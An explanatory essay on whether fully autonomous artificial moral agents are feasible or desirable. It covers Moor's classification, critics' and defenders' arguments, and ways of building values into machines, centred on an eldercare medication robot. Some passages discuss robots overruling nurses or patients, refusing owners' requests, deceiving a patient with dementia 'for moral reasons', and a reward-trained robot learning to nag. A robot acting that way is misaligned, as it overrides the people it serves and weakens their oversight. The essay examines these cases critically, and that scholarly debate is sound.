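# Fully autonomous artificial moral agents: why their feasibility and desirability are doubted

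## What it means for a robot to decide moral questions alone

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a robot or program that reasons about moral questions and acts on the result without a person's input at the time. Philosophers and computer scientists study such machines in a field called machine ethics, and a few of them have built simple examples. Critics doubt that engineers can build a machine fit to settle moral questions alone, and they separately doubt that anyone should want one. A small domestic scene that recurs in this literature shows what the dispute is about.

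Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, ran a computer simulation of a robot that reminds an elderly woman living at home to take her medicine. She puts off the first reminder and acknowledges the second, but the robot's sensors show that she has not taken the dose. A care worker elsewhere reads the robot's log a few times a week. The robot has three options. It can report the missed dose to the care worker at once, which protects the woman's health but bypasses her. It can note the matter in the log and wait for the next dose, which respects her choice but does some harm to her health. Or it can remind her again, which leaves her free to refuse, though a robot that only ever reminds her achieves no more than one that only logs.

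The patient has an obvious claim to decide what happens next. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) quotes a resident's relative as saying of a robot that calls people to therapy sessions, "It should motivate but not decide." Every group in that study ranked residents' autonomy above care, although one respondent put safety first where staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards. A nurse could decide instead, but somebody or something has to choose to call the nurse, and that choice is not neutral. Ramanayake and Nallur's software, for example, scores an immediate report the same as disobeying the patient.

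Ramanayake and Nallur took the dilemma from the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who gave part of the decision to the robot. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they describe their work with Nao, a humanoid robot that can find the patient, bring the medicine and e-mail an overseer. The overseer, typically a physician, first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. The program then weighs three duties (to benefit the patient, to prevent harm and to respect her autonomy) and decides when to remind her again or e-mail the overseer. The overseer therefore sets the stakes in advance, and the robot decides how long the patient can refuse before it tells anyone.

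### Robots, autonomy and values

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, define an autonomous robot as an embodied artificial system with some capacity to make its own decisions and act on them in its surroundings. They contrast it with an automated machine such as a driverless underground train, which responds to different inputs but cannot deviate from its rules. Writers on artificial moral agents often don't require a body. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use "bot" for both robots and software.

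"Autonomy" is a more confusing term because engineers and philosophers mean different things by it. For an engineer, a machine is autonomous if it follows a complex program in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. Formosa and Ryan point out that a vehicle on a single pre-set route is not autonomous in this sense. Neither is a remote-controlled vehicle, but a car that drives many routes and responds to traffic by itself is. This sort of autonomy comes in degrees. Van Lier and colleagues rank machines by how much they can choose. Machines at the lowest level choose only the means to a goal that someone else has set, those further up choose the sub-goals, and those at the top, under a general instruction to keep learning, choose which goals and skills to pursue next.

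Philosophers usually also require that the agent act on its own reasons. Van Lier and colleagues call this motivational autonomy, and they call the bare ability to move by oneself operational autonomy. Some followers of Kant tie autonomy to ethics. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites Hooker and Kim's view that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, and rejects it on the evidence of human behavior. The Andersons' Nao is autonomous only in the engineer's sense. Nobody steers it when it decides when to give a second reminder, but its purposes come from its programmers and the physician.

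Van Lier and colleagues use "value" to mean a concept or judgement about what someone morally ought to do, as individuals and society define it. They take this definition from earlier work on value alignment, the problem of making a machine's goals and conduct accord with human values. Values differ from preferences. The woman's wish to skip a pill is a preference, while respect for her right to make that choice is a value, which can conflict with another value, her wellbeing.

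### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the classification that writers on machine ethics most often cite. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with the *ethical impact agent*, which is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount because engineers designed it to, and it contains no representation of honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A *full ethical agent* has these abilities as well as consciousness, intentionality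 (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human being.

All four kinds of ethical agent could be present in one sickroom. A plastic pill box is an ethical-impact agent, because its only moral significance is its effect on the patient's health. A dispenser that locks after releasing the day's dose is an implicit ethical agent. The robot Nao, which compares duties before it speaks, is a very limited explicit ethical agent. The nurse is a full ethical agent.

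The boundaries between these kinds of agent are not always firm. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that one machine can belong to more than one kind. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the word "agent" and argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Formosa and Ryan partly agree. They write that a kettle that can burn your hand does not act in any meaningful sense, and they reserve the term AMA for explicit and full ethical agents.

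Moor's best examples of explicit ethical agents were the fictional robots of Isaac Asimov, with whom histories of the field usually begin. In a 1942 short story, Asimov gave his robots three laws: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. In his stories, these laws come into conflict. In *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), bullies order a robot to dismantle himself, and he can neither disobey them nor fight them off. Waldrop's *AI Magazine* article *A Question of Responsibility* (1987) started from Asimov, and *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) credits it with the first use of the term "machine ethics". In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject for computer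 scientists and philosophers, which *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reviewed. The Andersons also edited the 2011 volume *Machine Ethics*. Susan Anderson described the field's ultimate goal as creating "autonomous ethical machines".

### What counts as an AMA, and what "fully autonomous" adds

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two technology ethicists who oppose building artificial moral agents (AMAs), define an AMA as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without direct real-time input from a human user. They add that the reasoning must aim beyond safety and security, which excludes cash machines and locking dispensers.

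They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role, which means making the moral decision. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and links a caller's breathing and speech patterns to the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on those calls, but Corti only informs the operator, who makes the decision and is responsible for it. A medicine robot could likewise tell the nurse that the dose is still in the tray and let her decide what to do, though someone would still have to decide in advance how soon it tells her.

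AMAs also differ in the range of moral problems they can handle, and Formosa and Ryan describe the two ends of that range. A *domain-specific* AMA handles the moral problems of one area. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's Ethical Governor applies the laws of war to a military robot, and the Andersons' MedEthEx deals with medical ethics, but neither could handle the other's problems. Formosa and Ryan's example is a car that, in an unavoidable crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest, on the principle that maximising total happiness is right. They call this judgement simplistic, but it is explicit and can be applied to new crashes. A *general-purpose* AMA would cope with almost any situation, including moral problems that nobody designed it for. It would do whatever a full ethical agent does, without necessarily being conscious. The distinction holds whether engineers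 write the principles in, train the machine on examples or do some of both.

The phrase "fully autonomous" has several meanings. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in a scheme that Formosa and Ryan compare with Moor's, uses it for machines that correspond to full ethical agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* applies it to a system that can change its own goal. Both uses depend on the machine's internal workings. The arrangements around the machine matter more for the question of who decides about the medicine, so here a fully autonomous AMA is one that makes and carries out moral decisions in open settings, with no human deciding, approving or correcting them at the time.

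Full autonomy adds two conditions to the plain definition of an AMA. The robot works in an open setting, where it meets situations its designers did not foresee, and nobody stands ready to approve its decisions or correct them as they happen. Nao meets neither condition. It chooses among a handful of actions, and when the stakes rise it e-mails a person, who takes over. The Andersons want a similar limit on machines in general, which they believe should make no autonomous decisions in cases where ethicists disagree. A fully autonomous successor to Nao would have to judge whether the woman is confused or simply determined, weigh her refusal against whatever else is going on in the house, and then accept the refusal, argue with her or call an ambulance, with no one in a position to stop it.

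The range of situations a robot can handle and the amount of supervision it gets can vary separately. A general-purpose AMA might work under a nurse's supervision for years. The swerving car can do very little, yet no passenger could approve its choice in the time available. Full autonomy in this sense also doesn't require consciousness, so a robot could have it and still fall well short of Moor's fourth kind.

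### Working alone and working with people

For decades engineers could leave most of this aside because they kept dangerous robots away from people. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, observe that the intelligent machines of the previous fifty years either ran inside a segregated space, the "working envelope", or could not do damage. Human-robot collaboration removes this separation. People and robots work on the same task towards a shared goal, and each depends on what the other does. For example, a robot collaborates with a carer when they lift a patient out of bed together, but not when it mops the corridor while the carer does the lifting.

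Collaboration requires each side to anticipate the other. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) describes how a person or robot may infer a teammate's goal from a series of actions, and may conclude that a different goal would serve the team better. It argues that robots may be able to align with a team's goals, but that values remain "in the human domain", because it is doubtful that anyone can codify social values clearly enough for a machine to judge actions by them.

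Suppose a nurse is in the kitchen when the woman refuses her medicine. The nurse can ask why, listen to her tone and tell the robot to leave it. If the robot reports the refusal to a doctor anyway, it has overruled a competent person who was present, and the nurse must now work around a robot whose actions she cannot predict. A robot alone with the patient does not overrule a nurse, but it has nobody in the room to consult, and calling someone outside takes time and gives the patient less privacy. The case for letting the robot decide is therefore stronger when it works alone, but people are also less likely to catch its mistakes. Caregivers already see difficulties with robots that work alongside people. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), one caregiver raised the question of accountability if a robot malfunctions while moving a patient, and some feared that heavy reliance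 on robots would limit human decision-making.

### Can it be built, and should it be?

Moor distinguished whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether people should let it. A robot may be competent to choose a person's next meal, and she may still, with good reason, prefer to choose for herself. But he thought a machine's greater competence could also be a reason to let it decide. He judged the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina dangerously incompetent, and thought a machine might have distributed aid more capably and fairly.

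Whether AMAs are feasible and whether they are desirable both depend on the kind of AMA, and some apparent disagreements arise because writers mean different machines. Formosa and Ryan think that basic domain-specific AMAs can be built now, that general-purpose ones are a more distant prospect, and that conscious ones would require a technological leap. Van Lier and colleagues call the technical realisation of artificial moral agents "not very realistic", but they mean an agent that *chooses* to be guided by moral standards, which on one account they cite would need something like artificial consciousness. Their claim is therefore compatible with the swerving car. They also ask whether it is ethical to create something with agency, or perhaps awareness, while people go on using machines as instruments. That is a serious question about a full ethical agent, but it hardly arises for a reminder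 program.

The answers about feasibility and desirability can also affect each other. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) describe full autonomy in therapy, meaning the ability to adapt to any event in a session, as "currently unrealistic and not desired", because the robot's choices will be imperfect and some therapy requires every action to suit the patient. This objection to desirability rests on a limit of feasibility, so a good enough robot would remove it. Moor's point about the meal is different because it already assumes that the robot is competent. A fair way to test any objection to AMAs is to imagine a robot that judges the woman's refusal as well as the best nurse would, and see whether the objection still stands. The workshop's objection would no longer apply, but the relative who wanted a robot to motivate and not decide would have no reason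 to change their mind.

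## The reasons given for building such robots

Few philosophers who write about artificial moral agents openly argue for building them. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found one that openly advocates the technology, two that clearly oppose it and seven that take neither side. Formosa and Ryan wrote the paper in favor, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote one of the two against. The review left out technical papers, so it probably undercounts the people who build such machines.

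Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collected the defenders' reasons to reject them. They say there are six but discuss seven: AMAs are inevitable, AMAs would prevent harm, robots are becoming too complex to govern in any other way, people would trust AMAs more, AMAs could refuse immoral orders, AMAs would judge better than people do, and building AMAs would teach us about morality. Formosa and Ryan answered all seven. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons and the roboticist Alan Winfield. The contributors often disagree with one another and sometimes side with the critics.

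### Inevitability and the emergency line

The argument from inevitability is that robots will need to reason morally because they are moving into hospitals, homes and roads, where their decisions can hurt people. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), defend this argument, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote them as calling artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, adds that any ordinary situation can become morally charged, meaning that whatever the robot does, including nothing, may harm someone.

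Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this argument covers too many machines. If every machine that might harm someone needs moral reasoning, then a factory robot needs it, and so do a phone and a fridge if harm includes leaking personal data. A therapy dog also works among frail people, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics.

Their main objection to the claim that such robots are inevitable is that a robot can work in a morally charged setting without taking over the moral role. Corti, a program that advises emergency operators about heart attacks, is a counterexample because the operator still decides. Defenders might mean only that robots will inevitably work in such settings, which is true but unimportant, since hospital coffee machines already do.

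The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies that Corti is the wrong example because it isn't autonomous and cannot get help to anybody without the operator. If engineers automated the whole emergency service, he argues, the machine would also take on the moral side of the operator's job. Alejandro Rosas, another philosopher, doubts this, because once Corti could recognise a heart attack as reliably as a person can, it could send an ambulance under a fixed rule, much as a cash machine pays out money, without any moral reasoning. This works until there are too few ambulances for every caller and somebody has to decide who waits.

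Several defenders don't claim that AMAs are inevitable. Formosa and Ryan note that inevitability is not a reason to favour something, and is at most a reason not to bother opposing it. The Andersons say they foresaw only autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, expects a shortage of carers to make AMAs necessary. Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and he reported in 2019 that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. The exception is the philosopher Erica Neely, who finds it implausible that people will stop short of machines general enough to need morals.

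The dispute is over whether people will automate whole tasks or keep a person in charge of the moral part. Companies and governments will decide that. Reiter and colleagues point out that regulation could require human oversight of morally sensitive decisions. Fossa accepts that people could forbid delegating such tasks, but he thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds.

### Preventing harm

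Scheutz gives the most detailed argument from harm. He imagines how robots that already have safety features could still hurt someone. For example, a warehouse robot stops suddenly because it senses a person nearby, and a worker who was about to dash past runs into it. Designers cannot foresee every such case, and they have even less control over a robot that learns as it works.

He then tries to repair a robot's decision rule one step at a time. Suppose the rule is to do action A in situation S, and A is wrong there. The designer can give the robot a list of forbidden actions to check first. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the list. In some situations, every option will now be forbidden. The robot could fall back on the action with the highest utility, its overall score for benefits minus drawbacks. But the highest-scoring action may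 be to call for help and wait beside a badly wounded person, because carrying them to hospital would use too much energy. The designer can include moral drawbacks in the score, but must then decide how to weigh them against energy use, and the right weighting may change from one situation to the next.

Scheutz concludes that people could either ban autonomous robots, which he thinks is unrealistic, or build robots that recognise and resolve moral problems in human-like ways. In his main example, a patient at home wakes in excruciating pain and asks a care robot for a painkiller. The robot's information shows that the drug would be harmless, but the robot must consult a supervisor before giving any medication, and the wireless connection is down.

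Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have always dealt with dangerous machines through safety features and limits on where they are used, and that defenders who want only these protections should call their robots safe, not moral. Formosa and Ryan think safety is not enough in three kinds of case. First, a robot that only avoids causing harm won't pull a drowning person out of a river. Second, a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to put one person's safety before another's. Third, safety can conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses her pills. Fossa gives a starker version of the third case, in which a dying woman of sound mind decides to stop eating and a robot keeps feeding her without injuring her.

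These cases show that a safe robot can still act wrongly. But to show that the robot should make the decision itself, Formosa and Ryan also need the premise that handing it to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. The dispute depends on this premise, which is plausible for a car about to crash but much less plausible for the woman who has stopped eating, since a doctor would have days to talk to her. Scheutz's patient falls somewhere in between. The robot has to choose only because the connection failed, and a second phone line or a standing permission to give harmless painkillers would have removed the need for it to reason morally.

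### Complexity

Defenders also argue that robots have become too complex for engineers to predict what they will do in new situations. Engineers can't judge in advance whether an unpredictable action is right, the argument goes, so the robot has to judge for itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where an unpredictable machine operates. Nobody can foresee the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it can't hurt anyone because it only plays Go. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car on a public road isn't confined in this way. They therefore disagree about whether a robot would still be worth having if it were restricted to certain settings.

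Defenders do not agree that complexity is the right reason. Winfield rejects it because the real world makes even simple robots somewhat unpredictable. Rosas thinks the breadth of a robot's knowledge matters more. A robot that could learn about anything would learn how people get hurt, and he thinks it unwise to build one without teaching it that hurting them is bad. The Andersons claim that a learned ethical principle governing everything a robot does can ideally keep its conduct ethical even in situations nobody anticipated. They say they have observed this in their own projects, but they design their machines for particular domains such as elder care, so this is weak evidence about open settings.

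The psychologist Bertram Malle makes a related argument about robots that work with people, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). Human behavior varies too much for engineers to script a robot's responses to it, but people predict one another fairly well, partly because they share norms about what to do and whose job it is to do it. Malle infers that a robot also needs these norms to understand its human partners. This is a good reason for a robot to know the norms, but not by itself a reason for it to settle conflicts between them, since in many hospitals one of those norms is that the nurse decides.

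### Trust and reliance

Some defenders hope that people would trust robots more if the robots had moral limits. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins follow the philosopher Annette Baier, who distinguished trust from reliance by how people feel when it fails. You feel betrayed when a friend abandons you, but only disappointed when your car doesn't start. People don't usually attribute intentions to objects, so on this view they rely on machines and can trust only the people and institutions behind them. Those people and institutions can earn trust through codes of conduct for designers and certification of the development process, neither of which requires a moral robot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that public acceptance would not make a robot morally acceptable, just as location tracking on phones may be wrong even though many people accept it.

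Formosa and Ryan think people can trust a robot in two senses. People can rely on it to work, as they rely on a toaster, and they can understand the principles it acts on, much as they understand that a friend helps because she cares. As evidence that a robot can betray people, not just malfunction, Formosa and Ryan cite research in which people blamed robots for their actions. But this shows only that people treat robots as if they could betray someone, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that these people are mistaken.

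The critics also accuse the defenders of inconsistency, because they call robots unpredictable when they argue from complexity and then ask people to trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins weaken this charge themselves when they admit that one might trust an unpredictable person. The charge is weaker still because a robot's next action can be unpredictable even when the limits on its actions are known. Nobody can foresee which move AlphaGo will make next, only that it will be legal. Similarly, a patient might not know when her robot will next remind her to take her pills, but still be sure that it will never force her to take them. Rosas argues that unpredictability is dangerous in a robot that knows a great deal about the world and has no moral limits, so giving it limits is a way to make it trustworthy. The defenders can therefore consistently call robots unpredictable and ask people to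 trust them, provided that the limits hold in situations nobody foresaw.

Moral reasoning does not necessarily increase trust. Formosa and Ryan point out that it can make a machine harder to predict. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it is faulty, but a weapon with built-in ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. A care robot might, for moral reasons, deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust gives no general reason for or against AMAs. Winfield noted in 2019 that no field trial had tested the claim that moral reasoning increases trust. He would prefer robots that explain themselves. An elderly woman could then ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and see whether it did that. He expects her trust to depend on whether the robot behaves as she predicted, and doubts that it would depend on the robot's ethics.

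### Refusing immoral orders

In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. Defenders argue that a robot with morals could refuse such requests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such a robot restricts its owner's freedom and that the right response is often unclear. For example, a woman who has been drinking may need her car to escape a violent partner, or an elderly person may ask for a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary alcohol ignition lock is no better, since it stops the woman whatever her reason for driving.

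Neely, in Poulsen and colleagues, calls this "a pretty bad reason for developing AMAs". She observes that someone can drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person's head, yet nobody concludes that all objects should be light. She thinks whether the robot should fetch the wine depends on what the robot is for. If its owner uses it as an extra pair of hands, it should fetch the glass. If the owner has asked it to look after her health, it has some reason to refuse, though less if she is dying and wants only to be comfortable.

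Winfield adds that a moral robot can also be misused. He and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. The argument from misuse therefore requires both a robot that can tell a bad order from a good one and some assurance that nobody can tamper with its rules. Winfield's experiment suggests that such assurance is hard to give when a few lines of code contain all the rules.

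### Would a robot judge better than a person?

Some defenders claim that robots could be morally better than people. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few human beings live as moral saints but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich proposed that humans leave the planet to machines. Malle makes a more modest claim in Robohub, that a robot need not be selfish, that anger and fear will not distort its decisions, and that it will have a limited role with fewer norms to learn. He still prefers a partnership, in which people and robots check each other, to a contest over who is more moral.

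The claim that robots would be morally better than people requires a standard of comparison. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that it presupposes both moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants, and our ability to know these truths. Both assumptions are controversial. Error theorists deny that there are any moral truths, and moral sceptics deny that we can know them. If a machine output a moral truth that no person had recognised, we would have to take it on faith. A robot's consistency also has little value unless we already know that its answers are right.

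Formosa and Ryan say that they need no such assumption. They imagine a car that must either hit a tree and kill its passenger or drive on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but a computer may have time to weigh the moral considerations, and they think it is morally better to do so before a life-and-death decision. Most people would agree, whatever they think about realism. But Formosa and Ryan are comparing how the two decisions are made, not the decisions themselves. A car that weighs everything carefully but gives the wrong weight to the child may make a worse decision than a driver who acts on instinct.

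Rosas gives a better reply, that people already agree on a good deal, including human rights, and a robot can be better or worse at respecting what they agree on. We can compare a robot with a soldier under the laws of war without first deciding what makes those laws right. The Andersons similarly train their machines on cases where ethicists agree about the answer.

If "better" means more reliable by standards that people share, the claim doesn't need moral realism, but it covers far fewer cases. A robot might well outdo a tired nurse at noticing a missed dose or being as patient with the last person of the night as with the first. But when experienced nurses disagree about how long to let a competent patient refuse, there is no shared standard by which the robot's answer could be better than theirs. Dietrich's proposal to replace humanity would need something much closer to the realism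 that van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that, according to some philosophers and psychologists, moral judgement requires emotion, which robots lack. Formosa and Ryan answer that humans may need emotions to make good decisions without every agent needing them, and that engineers can program something that functions as guilt does, without the feeling. Neely notes that the main ethical theories do not require an agent to feel. The Andersons think robots are better off without emotions, since people get carried away by theirs, but they insist that a robot must recognise the feelings of the people it deals with. Scheutz, another defender, expects that a human carer facing the patient in pain would draw on empathy as well as rules. They disagree about the role of empathy. A robot could have a substitute for it if empathy only alerts the carer to suffering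 and moves her to act, but not if feeling for the patient is part of judging well.

There is little evidence that any existing robot makes better moral decisions than a person. Winfield built a robot that tried to stop others from falling into a hole, and it could not always save everyone. He concluded from these experiments that it is "a fallacy" to suppose that robots resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that people might lose the skill of making moral decisions if they left them to robots, even ones that judged better than people.

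### Learning about morality by building machines

The last reason is that trying to program ethics will teach us about ethics. Gips hoped that it would expose hidden assumptions in ethical theories, and Moor has made a similar case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. Experiments suggest that emotion, evolution and irrelevant features of the situation influence this reasoning.

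This objection applies to claims about human psychology, but the defenders are mostly interested in what people ought to do. Formosa and Ryan report that the Andersons claim to have used MedEthEx to find a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. The program extracted it from expert judgements about particular cases. Formosa and Ryan concede that someone might have found the principle without a machine.

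This is probably the reason machine ethicists support most. Winfield, who is sceptical about using AMAs in the real world, builds them to find out whether anyone can model moral behaviour on a computer. But it only justifies research. The experts' judgements contained the principle whether or not a robot ever acted on it, and an advisory program in a university would have been enough to find it.

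### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that machine ethicists now bear the burden of proof, and call for a moratorium on commercializing robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect users, bystanders and society at large from the products while letting academics continue to study the questions. Winfield called a moratorium premature in 2019 because commercial development hadn't begun. If AMAs ever became practical, he would want public consultation first, then stricter oversight than other robots receive.

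A 2020 commentary in the same journal opposed the moratorium and offered a presumptive case for allowing the sale of AMAs. It objected that a ban would be paternalistic because it would coercively restrict the choices of informed, willing buyers. If the danger is that manufacturers mislead customers, governments have milder remedies. The commentary also noted that the drunk driver's dilemma can arise with ignition locks, and that this isn't obviously a reason to ban them.

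The commentary is right that the failure of seven arguments for AMAs is not enough to justify a moratorium, because people don't ordinarily have to prove that the world needs a product before selling it. Its point about paternalism is less convincing for care robots, because a care home resident may have had no say in the purchase, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins meant to protect residents as well as buyers.

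### Some robots in some settings

Even if all the replies to the critics succeed, they support much less than full moral autonomy. Formosa and Ryan claim only that some machines should become artificial moral agents for some purposes, and they allow that people may want to keep a human in charge of weapons. Their best example, a car about to crash, needs moral judgement for only one narrow kind of problem.

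The defenders who design care robots want less than full autonomy. Poulsen would give the robots "limited moral freedom" within situations that designers have set in advance, and would always put safety first. He describes a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer because the user values independence, but takes back control if the user is about to hit someone.

Rosas and Neely come closest to defending full autonomy. They argue that a robot with general intelligence, moving freely among people, would meet so many kinds of moral problem that it would need its own moral judgement. Neely adds that a person could not practically intervene in every interaction. Rosas would still deny the robot the freedom to set morality aside for its own benefit. They may be right about what such a robot would need, but that doesn't give people a reason to build one or let it move freely, only a reason to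 give it morals if they do.

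## How human values have been built into robots

Engineers have tried to give machines moral values in three main ways. In top-down methods, programmers write a moral principle into the machine. In bottom-up methods, the machine learns from examples of good and bad conduct. Hybrid methods combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 review by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, credits this division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and colleagues. The review covers 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, found by searching eight databases and following up the results.

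Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the moral theory behind each machine, and after several rounds they still disagreed about four of the papers. Of the 18 authors who commented on the classifications, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. So even specialists can't always tell which moral theory a program contains. Tolmeijer and colleagues also warn that philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to program, and that computer scientists working alone may program a faulty version of a theory.

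### Adding up welfare

The simplest top-down method is utilitarian. The program takes each action open to the robot, estimates how well off everyone would be afterwards, and picks the action with the highest expected total. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [W₁(s) + W₂(s) + … + Wₙ(s)]

where *s* is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot does *a*, and W₁(s) to Wₙ(s) are the welfare levels of the *n* people affected.

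To apply this to the elderly woman who has not taken her medicine, the designers need probabilities and a scale of welfare. Suppose a hospital stay would lower her welfare by 100 units. If the robot only logs the missed dose, she has a 2% chance of being hospitalised. Another reminder cuts the chance to 1% but annoys her a little, and a report to the care worker cuts it to 0.1% but makes her resentful.

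| Action | Expected loss from hospital | Annoyance or resentment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it and wait | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Remind her again | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Report it | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 |

With these numbers the robot reminds her again. If every risk is twice as high, the totals become −4.0, −2.2 and −1.7, and the robot reports her. A doctor would struggle to say which estimate is right for a particular patient, and nobody can measure resentment in the same units as a hospital stay.

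The calculation includes the woman's right to decide only as 1.5 units of resentment, a problem that better measurements would not fix. A report that she never found out about would therefore count as no harm to her. The formula also counts everyone's welfare, so if a report would reassure her three anxious children, enough relief on their part would outweigh her objection.

### Forbidding actions

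Other programs rule out certain actions instead of adding up welfare. The programmer writes a list of constraints, and the program deletes every action that violates one of them:

Permitted actions = {a : a violates no constraint}

A robot can be designed to rule out any action that breaks a set constraint, then choose among the remaining actions by some ordinary measure, such as speed or battery use. Arkin's Ethical Governor treats the laws of war as constraints of this kind.

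A constraint handles the secret report better than the utilitarian formula does. If the robot must never pass on medical information without consent, reporting the woman is wrong whether or not she finds out. But suppose the robot must also never leave a patient at risk of serious harm. Once she has refused several reminders, the second constraint forbids waiting and the first forbids reporting her, so the robot has no permitted action left. Scheutz described the same problem with his lists of forbidden actions.

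Asimov ranked his rules so that a robot always follows the higher one when two conflict. The Andersons reject this approach in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Susan Anderson argues that no duty should be absolute, as the top duty in a ranking would have to be. Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing, but not when the robot's user is in danger of great harm. Whichever way the programmer ranks self-maintenance and preventing harm, the robot will sometimes act wrongly.

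A Kantian program would test the principle behind an action instead of checking the action against a list. In a proposal Formosa and Ryan describe, the machine checks whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction. Kant's example was a false promise to repay a loan. If everybody in need of money made such promises, nobody would believe them, and they would no longer secure a loan. The result of the test depends heavily on how the programmer describes the action. The same action by a robot could be described as "tell the nurse when a patient misses a dose", which passes easily, or as "pass on what people would rather keep private", which may not.

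All these programs also need to recognise when a rule applies. A ban on sharing information without consent is easy to write, but the robot still has to work out whether "oh, do what you like" counts as consent.

### Learning from examples

In a bottom-up method, the system learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rule. The designers might collect thousands of missed doses, each with a description of the drug, the delay and what the patient said, together with a nurse's verdict on whether to report it. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the nurses' verdicts. For a new case, the network returns a verdict or a probability. Formosa and Ryan compare this to training a program to recognise cats, and note that the verdicts could come from experts or a crowd.

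They use this method to answer the objection that nobody can define ethics precisely enough for a computer. People also struggle to write down how an expert plays Go, yet machines learned to play it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a game of Go ends with a score that shows who played better. A robot that reports the woman gets no score, so its designers can only compare its choice with what some nurse would have done.

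Michael Anderson finds it hard to see how anyone could guarantee that deep learning systems will behave ethically, because they are black boxes built from data that nobody has vetted. Without a guarantee, he doubts that people will accept them. For example, a network might learn to report patients who speak slowly, because the nurses in its examples usually reported confused patients, who often speak slowly. The network would still agree with the nurses most of the time, and nobody could find the mistake by reading its numerical weights.

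Another bottom-up method, reinforcement learning, lets the machine try things out and gives it a numerical reward for good results. If designers reward a medicine robot only for doses swallowed, it may learn to nag. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) discusses two remedies for software agents. An "artificial conscience" is an added model of morality that influences the agent's choices, and "ethical prompting" puts moral instructions into the text that a language model receives. In text-based games, agents with these additions behaved more ethically than agents without them. This is some evidence that the additions work, but the result may not carry over to robots, which have to work out what is happening from their cameras instead of reading a description.

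### MedEthEx and EthEl

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen think hybrid methods are the most promising, and both of Formosa and Ryan's main examples are hybrids. Arkin adds an Ethical Adaptor to his governor. The adaptor updates the constraints based on the results of the robot's actions, but it can only make them more restrictive.

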